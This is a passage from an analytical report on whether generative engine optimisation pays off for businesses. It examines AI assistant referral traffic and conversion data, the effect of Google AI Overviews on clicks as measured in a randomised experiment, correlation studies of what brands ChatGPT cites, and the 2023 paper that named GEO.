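These advertising results don't measure the value of unpaid visibility, because ads and recommendations reach people in different ways. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for waterproof hiking boots. It recommends a pair because they seem to suit the request, and a reader who clicks has already seen the reasons. The ad below the answer appears because a company paid for it, and it may show boots that the answer didn't mention. Unpaid visitors converted about six times as often as visitors from the ads (2.21% against 0.37%), so a company that judged its unpaid visibility by its advertising results would greatly underestimate it.

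The 2.21% is also an unreliable forecast for GEO. It describes people ChatGPT referred to shops it already recommended, perhaps because those shops suited them best. If GEO gets a shop into answers where it is a weaker match, the extra visitors may buy less often.

Kaiser and Schulze also estimate that ads in ChatGPT reduced its unpaid referrals to shops by 6–8%. OpenAI introduced the ads country by country and had not yet brought them to the European Union when the study's data ended in August, so they compared countries with ads to the EU. They used each shop's visits from Google search to account for changes in demand. The people who still came from ChatGPT bought as often as before, so a shop with unchanged visibility would lose roughly the same share of its revenue from ChatGPT.

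### Sales that analytics software credits to Google

Both of Kaiser and Schulze's studies use last-click crediting, which assigns a whole sale to the channel that brought the customer to the shop for the visit in which she bought. Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT for an espresso machine, and it recommends a $400 model and links to a shop. If she clicks the link and buys, ChatGPT gets credit for the $400. If she clicks, leaves, and returns through Google the next day to buy, Google gets the credit and the ChatGPT visit counts as earning nothing, which lowers ChatGPT's revenue per session. If she never clicks the link but searches Google for the shop by name and buys, Google again gets the credit, but ChatGPT's revenue per session doesn't change because no ChatGPT visit was counted.

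GA4's model for dividing credit can give ChatGPT some credit when a shopper clicks its link and later returns another way to buy, but not when she only reads its answer. Kaiser and Schulze acknowledge that their method understates channels where people mainly discover products, and they suggest experiments on individual websites. The understatement may be largest for complex products, because people take longer to decide and have more time to return another way.

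Richardson thinks these missing sales explain why his clients' referrals have grown so fast while their revenue from AI has stayed small. He calls this combination evidence that "the meter is broken". But referrals that grew 77% from almost nothing would still bring in little revenue, even if no sales were hidden. Studies that follow people's browsing are better evidence for his view. In one he cites, by Profound, only about 2.5% of the visits that followed AI conversations carried an identifiable AI referral. Similarweb's figure was 8.8%.

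As a rough calculation, suppose AI referrals bring a shop 0.1% of its revenue and visitors spend the same amount however they arrive. Using Similarweb's 8.8%, everyone who visited after a recommendation would account for about 1.1% of revenue. Some of them would have come anyway. If recommendations caused 56% of these visits, as Similarweb's comparison with competitors implies, they produced about 0.6% of the shop's revenue. Using Profound's 2.5% instead of 8.8% raises that to about 2.2%. The true value could therefore be 6 to 22 times what analytics software shows and still be a small part of the business. For a shop with annual sales of $21 million, though, 0.6% is $126,000 a year.

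Last-click crediting can also give ChatGPT too much credit, because some people have already chosen a product and only ask which shop has it cheapest. Adobe says Cyber Monday shoppers used AI to find the best deals and specific items, as well as to get recommendations. If more people now turn to AI after choosing a product, the conversion rate of visitors from AI would rise even if its recommendations persuaded no more people to buy.

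## SE Ranking: is traffic from AI assistants still growing?

A company might accept a poor return from AI assistants now if it expected a good one soon, but whether that makes sense depends heavily on how fast AI traffic grows. The invented website gets 100,000 visits a month from Google and about 112 conversions from AI assistants, each worth $250. If GEO cost $10,000 a month and raised those conversions by 10%, it would bring in about $2,800 a month, for a net loss of about $7,200. The company would break even once AI traffic was about 3.6 times as large, if visitors kept converting at the same rate.

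| AI traffic each year | Months until GEO breaks even | Total loss by then |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruples | 11 | about $48,000 |
| Doubles | 22 | about $96,000 |
| Grows by a third | 53 | about $231,000 |

The company would then still have to earn back the earlier losses. Early spending is also worthwhile only if it buys something that lasts. If the same visibility will cost the same in 2029, the company would do better to wait.

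### One series, several growth rates

SE Ranking sells SEO software, including a tool that tracks brands in AI answers. *AI traffic grew 16x from 2024 to 2026* (Deda, 2026) used Google Analytics data from 101,574 websites connected to that software. AI assistants sent 0.02% of all traffic to these websites in 2024, 0.24% in 2025 and 0.32% in the first four months of 2026. The monthly share peaked at 0.3511% in October 2025, fell until December and then partly recovered.

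| Comparison | AI share of traffic | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 to early 2026 | 0.02% to 0.32% | 16 times |
| 2025 to early 2026 | 0.24% to 0.32% | up by a third |
| January to April 2026 | about 0.29% (implied) to 0.33% | up 13% |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | 0.35% to 0.33% | down 6% |

The headline figure of 16 times is correct, but most of that growth came between 2024 and 2025, when the share rose twelvefold from about 0.02%. Because that starting figure is rounded, the true overall multiple could be anywhere from 13 to 21. For a company setting next year's budget, the increase of about a third since 2025 is more useful.

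Even that growth came largely from September 2025, when AI's share of traffic rose by 51%, or about 0.10 percentage points. That increase is larger than the difference between the averages for 2025 and early 2026. ChatGPT accounted for roughly 90% of it. By April 2026, ChatGPT's share of traffic was 16% below its September level, which broadly fits the stall that Haynes found.

The growth in early 2026 came mainly from assistants other than ChatGPT, whose share rose by only 1.5% between January and April. Gemini's average for those months was more than three times its 2025 average, and Claude's was about four times its own, though both started from very little. If total AI traffic kept growing by 13% every three months, it would grow by 63% a year, and the invented company would break even after about two and a half years. But some of that 13% was a recovery from the December dip.

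Deda calls the peak and dip a seasonal pattern, which is hard to establish from one autumn. Data from the agency Previsible also suggest another cause. SEO-Day's *ChatGPT dominates AI referral traffic* reports that monthly ChatGPT referrals in that dataset fell from 448,412 to 213,345 in November 2025, while referrals from other assistants held steady. The ChatGPT referrals had recovered by December, when ChatGPT's traffic to SE Ranking's websites fell by 19%. If the season were responsible, traffic to the two sets of websites should have moved together.

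Growth also differs by region. In the United States, the share of website traffic from AI assistants rose by 64% from 2025 to early 2026 and was at its highest in the last month of data. In the European Union it rose by 33%, but it fell by 12% between February and April. In Britain it rose by 21% to 0.16%, about half the American share.

### After ChatGPT changed its links

SE Ranking's data end in April 2026, a week before ChatGPT made brand names in its answers more prominent and clickable. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Referral Traffic Near Triples Overnight* compares the week from 7 May with the week before and finds 157.7% more referrals. If ChatGPT's traffic to the websites in SE Ranking's data rose by as much, AI assistants' total share of those sites' traffic would have gone from 0.33% to about 0.7%, growing more in a week than in the previous year.

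The change probably didn't affect every website that much. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT commands 92% of AI referral traffic*, written by a co-founder of Previsible, reports 644,478 sessions from all AI assistants in May 2026. ChatGPT's sessions were therefore at most 44% higher than in the previous October, although most of May came after the change. ChatGPT's referrals to these websites could have risen 2.6-fold only if April's traffic was very weak.

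Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) calls the shift permanent because homepages kept their larger share of ChatGPT referrals. The weekly data stop in late May, about three weeks after ChatGPT's layout changed. That is long enough to rule out a brief spike from users' curiosity, but OpenAI could change the layout again.

Adobe's data also show faster growth than SE Ranking's. Rijo reports that AI traffic to US retail sites rose 693.4% in the 2025 holiday season from a year earlier. Adobe still found triple-digit growth across retail, travel, finance, media and technology in the second quarter of 2026. That quarter includes ChatGPT's link change, so its growth may overstate the underlying trend. Large retailers may have a better case for early investment than the average website.

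### Comparing traffic shares on one denominator

Published estimates of AI's share of website traffic range from about 0.2% to more than 1%. They differ partly because the same number of AI visits is a smaller share of traffic on a website with many direct visitors. The last column below compares AI visits with organic search visits, which avoids this problem.

| Data | Period | AI, % of visits | Organic search, % of visits | AI visits per 100 from search |
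|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE Ranking | Jan–Apr 2026 | 0.32 | 42.75 | 0.75 |
| Solis, 40 large US sites | Apr 2026 | 0.19 | 20.45 | 0.93 |
| WebFX | 2025 | 0.18 | 27.12 | 0.66 |
| Ahrefs, ChatGPT and Google only | Feb 2026 | 0.21 | nearly 40 | about 0.5 |
| Conductor | May–Sep 2025 | 1.08 | at most 42.4 | at least 2.5 |

The first three rows are closer together than you would expect from their AI shares, and Haynes's figure of 0.73 for all assistants falls among them. Solis's websites get a smaller share of their visits from AI than SE Ranking's do, but more AI visits for every 100 from search. Her sample consists of the ten leading websites in each of four industries, and well-known sites get many visitors who don't need a search engine to find them.

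The payments firm Stripe also inflates Solis's figure. It received about 1.09 million of the 7.36 million AI visits, mostly on login, payment and authorisation pages. Solis thinks most of these came from AI agents and assistants following links while carrying out tasks, rather than from consumers acting on a recommendation. Without Stripe's AI visits, the ratio falls from 0.93 to about 0.79, almost the same as SE Ranking's. AI's share of finance visits falls from 0.26%, the highest of the four industries, to about 0.155%, slightly below the 0.18% in retail. Her figures are estimates by the software company Semrush, not the websites' own analytics. They also count visits from Google's AI Mode as AI traffic, which adds 2% to 10% depending on the industry.

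In WebFX's 2.3 billion sessions, AI traffic grew by 796%, to about nine times its earlier level. Stacker describes this in one place as growth over two years and in another as year-on-year growth. Growth slowed during 2025, from a year-on-year rate of 3,431% in May to monthly rates between 260% and 889% from August to December. These rates are still high, but they are measured against months in 2024 with hardly any AI traffic.

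Conductor is the outlier. Its figure of 1.08%, reported in Search Engine Land's *AI sends 1% of website traffic*, comes from 3.3 billion US sessions on 13,770 domains. The report doesn't give organic search's overall share of traffic, but its highest share in any industry was 42.4%, in health care. AI assistants must therefore have sent at least 2.5 visits for every 100 from organic search, which is close to SEO Works' 2.56.

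Conductor found a much larger share of AI traffic than SE Ranking did. Growth can't explain the difference, because Conductor's data are older. Geography can't explain it either, because SE Ranking's figures imply that US websites got about 0.18% of their traffic from AI in 2025, a sixth of Conductor's share.

In Conductor's data, information technology companies got 2.8% of their visits from AI, eleven times the 0.25% for communication services companies. But even the lowest of the ten industries was above SE Ranking's US average, so a different mix of those industries can't fully explain why Conductor's average is higher. The kind of company probably matters more. Conductor sells search and AI visibility software to large businesses, whose websites AI assistants are likely to recommend more often than the small sites in SE Ranking's sample. The two companies may also count AI traffic differently.

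AI traffic is higher relative to search in a newer estimate. *Which of the top 1,000 websites get the most visits* (locaihost_data, 2026) used Similarweb's estimates for September 2026 and found that AI assistants sent 0.52% of visits to the 1,000 most popular websites. Organic search sent 28 times as many, so there were 3.6 AI visits for every 100 from search. But the sites with the largest AI shares were research, government and reference sites, few of which sell anything. Without an earlier figure for the same websites, we also can't tell how much of the 0.52% is growth.

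### Use of AI assistants and clicks from them

People are using AI assistants much more than they did a year ago. *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026) covers the latest estimate by Graphite, a marketing agency whose chief executive has disclosed that he benefits financially if AI is large and growing. Graphite estimates that people visited six chatbots' websites or used their apps 76 billion times in September 2026. *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a 37% increase in a year.

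An earlier edition, Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, put AI use worldwide at 56% of the size of search, or 28% after leaving out prompts that don't ask for information or advice. Graphite no longer makes this comparison because it can no longer do so reliably. In most of the data above, websites get less than one visit from AI assistants for every 100 from search, which is far below even the 28% figure.

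ChatGPT's sessions were largely flat from July 2025 to June 2026, according to Graphite. During those months, its referrals to SE Ranking's websites jumped by half, its referrals in Previsible's data halved and then recovered, and Similarweb measured a 2.6-fold rise in one week. Changes in use can't explain movements of this size. Three things determine the number of referrals:

**Referrals = sessions × links shown per session × clicks per link**

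Sessions can grow without adding any links if people use assistants for things other than seeking information. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that about one in five consumer ChatGPT messages seeks information and that roughly the same share is for writing. Someone who starts using ChatGPT every day to rewrite emails adds about 30 sessions a month to Graphite's total but probably no website visits.

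Most answers also contain no source to click. Similarweb found that 6.8% of US ChatGPT prompts produced citations in May 2026, up from 1.6% in June 2025. The rate was about 23% for travel and under 4% for professional services, so an airline has more to gain from growing use than an accountancy firm. However, Search Engine Land's *One in five ChatGPT clicks go to Google* reports Semrush data in which ChatGPT searched the web for 34.5% of queries, down from 46% in late 2024. The two figures measure different things, because an assistant can search without showing its sources, but in both cases most answers rely on what the model already knows.

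More citations don't necessarily bring more clicks either. On the 40 websites that Aleyda Solis examined, pages for people exploring or comparing options received 57% of citations but only 8.9% of AI visits. In each industry, AI answers cited a page with measurable AI traffic for less than 7% of the prompts that produced citations.

Growth in use has also shifted to Gemini, which seems to send websites fewer visitors per visit than ChatGPT does. Gemini had 27–28% of web visits to AI services in May 2026, but only 11.6% of AI referrals in SE Ranking's data for early 2026. ChatGPT had about 53% of the visits and 74.8% of the referrals, or roughly three times as many referrals per visit as Gemini. The true gap may be smaller, because people who click links in ChatGPT's app add to its referrals but not to its web visits. Still, websites may lose visitors when people switch from ChatGPT to Gemini,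 even if total use of AI assistants stays the same.

Large websites also take a disproportionate share of the clicks. Semrush found that just over 30% of ChatGPT's outbound clicks went to ten domains. The subheading of Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Isn’t Replacing Google, It’s Layering On Top* wrongly says that 95% went to "just a handful of sites". In the article itself and in Similarweb's *Is AI Replacing Search?*, 95% is the share of ChatGPT users who also use Google. (The user counts in Search Engine Journal's article, 461 million out of 494 million, make it 93%.)

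Google alone received more than 20% of those clicks, presumably in part from people looking up a company that ChatGPT had just named.

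## The AI Overviews experiment: what the traffic comparisons leave out

The October studies compared AI assistants with Google or organic search, but Google itself now answers many searches with AI. The studies therefore measured the traffic that ChatGPT and its competitors send to websites, and can't show the effect of AI search as a whole.

AI Overviews distort the comparison in two ways. GA4 counts clicks from Overviews as Google organic, so Google's total includes some visits that came from an AI answer. Other people read the Overview without visiting a website, so they don't appear in traffic reports.

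### How often Overviews appear

DataForSEO, a supplier of search data, tracks Google's results for 20 million keywords. An Overview appeared for 5.93% of them in September 2024 and 61.43% in August 2026, according to RevScope's *Google's AI Overviews cut clicks to websites by 40%* (2026).

DataForSEO's data mostly cover US searches in English, and these percentages are shares of keywords. If every keyword has equal weight, one with 250 searches a month counts as much as one with 250,000. In the third quarter of 2026, Overviews appeared for 58.59% of keywords with 201 to 300 monthly searches but only 48.62% of those with more than 600. The share of searches with an Overview is therefore probably below 61%. Relevant Audience's *AI Overviews now appear on 43% to 48% of Google queries* gives estimates from Similarweb and Semrush for July 2026, but neither estimate has a published method.

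The choice of keywords matters too. Xponent21's *AI Overviews Just Hit 75%* (2026) reports Overviews in 75% of personalised US results and 65% of non-personalised ones, based on a tracker of only 8,000 keywords.

DataForSEO's earlier figures were close to what people saw. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), based on the Pew Research Center's panel of US adults, found Overviews on about 18% of searches in spring 2025, compared with DataForSEO's 17.63% for April.

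Overviews are most common when people are looking something up, but they have spread to every kind of search:

| Purpose of the search | Q4 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Looking something up | 48% | 70% |
| Comparing options | 26% | 51% |
| Finding a particular website | 17% | 34% |
| Ready to buy | 11% | 29% |

### Hiding Overviews from some people

Saharsh Agarwal of the Indian School of Business and Ananya Sen of Carnegie Mellon University measured the effect of AI Overviews by removing them (*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, 2026). They recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, install an extension that recorded their browsing, and have a browsing history that showed regular use of the web.

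The 1,065 people who qualified took part for two weeks each, between 7 January and 10 February 2026. The extension assigned them at random to one of three groups. For 396 people, Google looked as usual. For 374, the extension hid every Overview and moved the ordinary results up. The other 295 went to AI Mode whenever they searched. More than 95% of people in the first two groups either noticed no change to Google or weren't sure.

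PPC Land reports the results from the June revision of the paper, which covers 68,089 searches by those two groups. Google produced an Overview for about 41% of them. On those searches, the groups behaved very differently:

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no such click | 73% | 54% |

Overviews reduced clicks to outside websites by 39.8% (38% in the April draft). When Google produced no Overview, the extension had none to hide, so the two groups should have clicked about equally often. In the April draft they averaged 0.63 and 0.66 clicks, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both groups also made about the same number of searches, so people who saw Overviews didn't make up for the lost clicks by searching more.

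The loss is smaller when averaged over all searches. Of every 100 searches, the 41 with an Overview lose an average of 0.25 clicks each, or about 10 of the 63 total clicks (16%). RevScope reports the researchers' figure as roughly 18.5%, which seems to include the small difference due to chance on searches without an Overview. If the invented website with 100,000 monthly visits from Google lost the average 16%, it would get about 119,000 without Overviews. The 19,000 lost visits are 26 times the 730 it gets from AI assistants.

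A particular website could lose much more or much less than the average. The effect appeared only when the Overview was at the top of the page, which was more than 80% of the time. In those cases, clicks on the first ordinary result fell from 0.23 to 0.12 per search. But Google chooses the position, so searches with an Overview lower down may differ in other ways.

The loss was also clear only for searches for information, which made up 71% of the total. The researchers found no reliable effect on searches by people who wanted a particular website or were ready to buy, but they had too few of those searches to rule one out. An accounting software company may therefore lose many readers of its article on depreciating a van but hardly any of the people searching for its price list.

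Google says that visitors who still click after seeing an Overview are of higher quality. Agarwal and Sen tested this by recording how long people stayed on the websites they visited, how often they returned to the results and how often they left within ten seconds. They found no meaningful difference between the groups, so the lost visits don't seem to have been of lower quality than the others. However, they didn't measure purchases, and people can spend time on a site without intending to buy anything.

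Across all searches, the AI Mode group clicked even less, averaging 0.36 clicks per search compared with 0.53 for people who saw Google as usual. But many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or found a way around it. Those who stayed may like AI answers, so Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

The experiment covers only desktop computers, and people may react differently to an Overview that fills a phone screen. People who do paid studies may also search differently from everyone else. RevScope mentions a separate 1,100-person experiment by Wang and colleagues, which also found that removing Google's AI features raised clicks to publishers.

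### What random assignment adds to a traffic chart

The experiment randomly assigned who saw Overviews, so anything else that affects clicks, such as ChatGPT use or other changes Google made that month, should have affected both groups about equally. That leaves the Overviews as the only explanation for the gap between the groups.

A chart of traffic before and after Overviews has no comparison group, so it can be misleading. In DataForSEO's figures for more than 2,000 websites, the click rate of the first ordinary result on desktop fell from 17.83% in September 2025 to 7.43% in August 2026. Overviews spread rapidly over the same period, but about 70% of the fall came between February and March, when the click rate dropped from 15.18% to 7.94% and the share of keywords with Overviews rose only from 42.79% to 43.38%. Something else probably caused most of that drop, such as a new page layout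 or a change in the searches that DataForSEO counted.

Ahrefs' *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* uses a better version of this method. It compares how click rates changed from December 2023 to December 2025 for 150,000 keywords with an Overview and 150,000 without. The second set helps account for changes that affected all searches. But Google tends to show Overviews for questions that AI can answer well, and people may have started taking those same questions to ChatGPT, which would also reduce clicks on Google.

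Two simple comparisons of searches with and without an Overview turn out to be roughly right, although it took an experiment to show this. Among the people in the experiment who saw Google as usual, searches with an Overview led to an average of 0.38 clicks and those without one led to 0.63, a gap of 40%. The randomized comparison found almost the same effect. Pew's panel members clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one, a gap of 47%.

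### Whether a link in the Overview brings the clicks back

An Overview usually links to several websites, and many companies pay for GEO in the hope of being one of them. Few people click these links. Agarwal and Sen say the links received about 8% of all clicks. If that means 8% of the clicks on searches with an Overview, it is about three clicks per 100 such searches. The ordinary results lost about 28 clicks per 100, so the links made up for roughly a tenth of that loss. Pew's panel members clicked a link in the Overview on only 1% of visits.

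DataForSEO estimates a much higher share, with these links getting more than 40% of clicks on pages with an Overview. Its figure comes from a model, while those from Pew and the experiment come from records of what people did. But Pew's data are from early 2025 and the experiment's are from early 2026, and Google has changed the product since then.

Even three clicks per 100 searches would make up about 2.3% of all clicks from Google to outside websites. On the invented website, that is 2,300 of the 100,000 monthly Google visits, three times as many as all AI assistants send. (If the 8% refers to clicks from all searches, the number is 8,000.) A company that wants visits from AI answers might therefore get most of them from Google.

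Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) examines what a link is worth to the brand that gets it. The study covers 53 brands and 2.43 billion impressions in Google's organic results, and it uses only searches with complete data for every month of 2025. An impression is one appearance of a link to the brand's website. For people looking something up, the averages for the year were:

| Search results | Clicks per million impressions |
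|---|---|
| No Overview | about 33,500 |
| Overview with a link to the brand | about 20,743 |
| Overview without a link to the brand | about 9,445 |

Brands with a link in an AI Overview got 120% more clicks per impression than brands without one, but still 38% fewer than brands on pages with no Overview. Seer recommends that companies treat getting these links as a core part of their work. But it says it can't claim the links caused the extra clicks, because well-regarded brands are more likely to get links.

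That problem could account for the whole difference. Suppose pages in first place on Google get clicks on 2% of impressions and pages in ninth place on 0.5%, whether or not the Overview links to them. Suppose also that the Overview links to 80% of the first-place pages and 10% of the ninth-place ones. With equal numbers of impressions, the linked pages would have an average click rate of 1.83% and the others 0.77%. The linked pages' rate would be 138% higher, even though the links had no effect on clicks.

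The 120% advantage of having a link also depends heavily on one client. Seer notes that this client accounts for 47% of the impressions in the group without a link, and only 0.20% of its impressions led to a click. Without that client, the group's click rate rises from 0.94% to about 1.61%, and the advantage shrinks to roughly 29%.

Seer found the opposite pattern in searches by people ready to buy. In January 2025, brands without a link in an Overview had a click rate of 4.17%, compared with 0.7% for brands with one. A link is unlikely to drive buyers away, so the two groups probably differ in other ways, such as which products people were searching for. The data on these searches are also limited.

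In October 2025, impressions for brands with a link more than doubled, from 15.8 million to 33.1 million, while clicks rose only from 398,798 to 400,271. Seer thinks impressions may have risen because the brands earned more links or because Google changed how it chooses them. If the brands did earn many new links, those links brought hardly any additional visitors.

A link in an AI Overview could still be valuable to a company that Google ranks too low for most people to notice, because it could bring visitors the company would otherwise miss. The link may also help people remember the company's name. To measure either effect, Google would have to add and remove links at random while leaving the rest of the page unchanged.

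Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* describes a test of a setting that lets owners keep their websites out of Google's AI features without affecting their ranking elsewhere in Search. Opting out wouldn't recover the clicks lost to AI Overviews, because Google could still show an Overview based on other websites.

### What Google now reports to website owners

Google Search Console is a free tool that shows website owners how their sites perform in Google's results. In June 2026, Google added a separate report on AI features, described in *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026). At first, the report gave only impressions, so owners could see how often Google's AI answers linked to their sites but not whether anyone clicked.

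On 1 December, Google began adding clicks and click rates from AI Overviews and AI Mode to Search Console, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*. Website owners can now separate these clicks from the rest of their Google traffic, which was impossible when Haynes and SEO Works published their studies. The Search Console report groups searches by topic because Google withholds individual searches for privacy reasons. It also doesn't show what visitors did on the website, so a company still can't tell how many of these clicks led to a sale.

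Google says that half of the websites that appear daily in its AI features have a higher click rate there than in Search overall, which means that about half don't. The first independent checks had conflicting results. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, saw a lower rate from AI features on most of the websites he examined, while Sanchez (2026), in *Search Console AI Clicks*, saw a higher rate on most of his agency's client websites. Both samples are small, and either result is consistent with Google's claim.

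A high click rate in AI features doesn't show that those features increase a website's traffic. The average click rate for search overall includes many impressions far down the page, where few people click, so a link in a prominent Overview can easily beat it. Some people who click that link would otherwise have clicked the website's ordinary result. Wilson-Beales also points out that the reports can't show how much traffic the AI features have displaced.

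### Google's advice, and paying twice for the same work

On 15 May, Google (2026) published a guide to appearing in its AI features, which it says are "rooted in our core Search ranking and quality systems". When somebody asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the AI runs several related searches, such as one for the best herbicides and another for removing weeds without chemicals. Google's ordinary ranking systems find pages for each search, and the AI writes its answer from those pages. A page can appear in the AI features only if Google has indexed it and can show it in ordinary results with a short extract.

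Google therefore recommends ordinary SEO, meaning useful original pages that its software can read. It tells owners to ignore several things that GEO sellers offer:

- special text files for AI systems, such as llms.txt
- breaking pages into small pieces
- rewriting text for AI
- arranging inauthentic mentions on other websites

It also warns that publishing separate pages for every way of phrasing a question, mainly to influence rankings or AI answers, breaks its spam rules. This matters to companies that respond to AI search by publishing many times more than before.

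Google has an interest in discouraging manipulation of its results, so its word isn't proof that these tactics fail. But it knows how its systems choose pages, and the agency Seer Interactive reached a similar conclusion from outside the company. Seer studied which pages get the first link in an Overview, using a sample of 8,500 keywords, and found the SEO playbook "largely unchanged". Seer sells GEO, so it had little reason to play down the difference between GEO and SEO. Practical Ecommerce points out that Google's guide doesn't necessarily apply to its Gemini assistant, and certainly not to ChatGPT or Claude.

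SEO and GEO are therefore largely the same work for Google's AI features. A company that already pays for SEO should ask an agency which tasks a separate GEO fee would add. It may end up paying twice for the same work if those tasks are making pages clearer and fixing technical faults. If part of the fee is for winning recommendations from ChatGPT, the company can judge that part by the evidence on AI assistants.

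The experiment also weakens the case for some ordinary SEO. A $500 article that would bring 1,000 visits from Google without Overviews would bring about 600 if an average Overview appeared on every search, raising the cost per visit from 50 cents to 83. This applies mainly to articles that answer general questions, where Overviews are common and the loss of clicks is well established. Work on product pages looks safer, though Overviews are spreading there too.

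A company can use the new click data to test whether its spending on AI visibility in Google is working, if it counts all its Google clicks. Suppose it rewrites a group of pages that get 1,000 clicks a month from ordinary results and none from AI answers. Afterwards, they get 930 from ordinary results and 100 from AI answers, while traffic to similar pages it didn't rewrite stays the same. The company has gained 30 clicks a month, but an agency could report the 100 clicks from AI answers as new visits.

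## Seer Interactive's 37 signals: does spending change what AI recommends?

Even if AI recommendations bring in customers, a company wastes its money on GEO unless the spending gets it recommended more often. Seer Interactive's *What If the Best GEO Strategy Is the One You Stopped Investing In?* looked for what the most visible brands have in common.

The study covers 62 brands: 10 flight comparison and booking sites; 17 cinema chains, ticket sellers and review sites; 15 sellers of payment software; and 20 database providers. For each brand, Seer counted the ChatGPT answers that linked to it and worked out the share of relevant answers that named it. It then checked whether either number was related to 37 other metrics, including links from other websites, mentions on TikTok and the cost of the brand's search ads.

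A few giants dominate these metrics. Some review sites in the cinema group had 689 million incoming links, and some regional chains had 9,500. Seer therefore compared rankings instead of raw numbers. Its main measure, the Spearman correlation, is 1 if the brands fall in the same order on both lists and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Seer ran about 350 tests and corrected for those that would look significant by chance. That left 21, and only five metrics passed in more than one industry. All five passed in the same two:

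| Metric | Travel | Databases |
|---|---|---|
| Domain authority (a score for a website's reputation) | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Links from sites with high domain authority | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Links from articles with "best" in the title | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| All incoming links | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Number of websites that link to the brand | 0.85 | 0.52 |

These five results are closer to one finding, because every row counts or weighs incoming links. They are also less secure than "350 tests" suggests. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong. For 21 of 350 tests to pass a single correction at the usual 5% level, each would need a p-value of 0.003 or less. The five p-values for databases run from 0.0045 to 0.019, so Seer seems to have corrected each industry separately, which is more lenient.

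No metric passed in three industries. Among sellers of payment software, links had no clear relationship with visibility, and ChatGPT seemed to recommend specialists over big general platforms. The only spending metrics cover search ads, and Seer found no reliable relationship between them and visibility. None of the 37 metrics measures what a brand spent on GEO.

### Links, fame and an extra dollar

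Seer warns that all its correlations may reflect a single cause, the size and fame of a brand. Suppose a famous travel site has links from 100,000 websites, a small rival has links from 1,000, and ChatGPT names the famous one far more often. The rival pays an agency $20,000 for links from another 500 websites. This will make the rival more visible if ChatGPT responds to links. But if ChatGPT responds to how often people write about a site, which is also why the famous site has so many links, the rival will gain almost nothing. The correlation could be 0.85 in both cases. Even in the first case, the rival couldn't use it to estimate how many more recommendations $20,000 buys, because it only compares rankings.

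Other studies disagree about links. Search Engine Journal's *New Data Reveals The Top 20 Factors Influencing ChatGPT Citations* reports that SE Ranking examined 129,000 domains and found that the number of websites linking to a domain best predicted its citations. Sites with up to 2,500 linking websites averaged 1.6 to 1.8 citations, and sites with more than 350,000 averaged 8.4. Even if links caused the whole difference, 140 times as many linking websites would bring only about five times the citations.

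Ahrefs, however, found very weak correlations between links and how often AI systems mention a brand. Mentions of the brand on other websites had a much stronger correlation, between 0.66 and 0.71. In another study by Seer Interactive, links were weak or neutral, while ranking on Google's first page had a correlation of about 0.65. The studies may disagree because the two that found links important counted citations, where an answer links to a page, while the other two counted mentions of the brand's name.

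Being cited by an AI is different from being recommended by it. Search Engine Journal reports that Lily Ray checked Google's AI Overviews for 100 "best of" searches about business software between April and June 2026. The Overviews cited 323 lists in which a brand had promoted itself, but in 224 of those cases (69%) they didn't recommend that brand. In 20,000 ChatGPT responses, Visibility Labs found a correlation of only 0.4 between being cited and being recommended. All the correlations in Seer's table are with citations, not recommendations.

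Evidence about changes over time is more relevant to spending. Seer Interactive found that AI visibility barely changed when press coverage and Wikipedia views surged around the Olympics. Earlier visibility was a much better predictor of later visibility. A short surge may still affect visibility once the coverage is in a model's training data, but a company paying by the month can't count on that.

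### The 2023 paper that named GEO

The claim that GEO raises visibility by 40% comes from *GEO* (2023), by Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, who gave the field its name. They collected 10,000 questions, kept 1,000 for testing, and built a simple imitation of an AI search engine, in which GPT-3.5 wrote an answer with citations from the top five Google results for a question. The researchers then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, such as adding statistics, quotations or keywords, and generated the answer again.

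Their main measure of visibility is a page's share of the answer:

**Visibility = words in sentences that cite the page, weighted by position ÷ all words in the answer**

The weight falls from nearly 1 for the first sentence to 0.37 for the last, because readers are more likely to see the beginning. If two pages support the same sentence, the researchers split its words between them. They then scaled the five pages' scores to add up to 100%.

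An unchanged page scored 19.3%, close to the 20% you would expect with five sources. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2%, a 41% improvement, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2%. Stuffing the page with keywords lowered it to 17.7%. In a smaller test on Perplexity, a working product, quotations produced a gain of about a fifth and statistics a gain of 9%.

So the 40% is an increase in a page's share of one answer, when the system was already reading that page. It doesn't measure clicks or sales. The gain also depends on what competitors do. When the researchers rewrote all five pages to cite more sources, the page that Google ranked fifth gained 115% and the first lost 30%. The shares always add up to 100%, so five competitors who all pay for the same work can't all increase their share.

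*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of later research, rejects 40% as a general claim because it is the best result on one metric in one set-up. The survey also expresses low confidence that honest GEO work lastingly improves visibility across several AI systems. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) gives one reason for doubt. Earlier tests assumed the AI would still find a page after it was rewritten, but a page that reads better to a language model can drop out of the search results the model works from.

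### Tests on working products

*Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of rewriting so far. The researchers invented 80 brands and published six versions of one product page for each, the original and five rewritten by different GEO methods. The specifications were identical and the prices nearly identical. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the six links and asked for a ranking.

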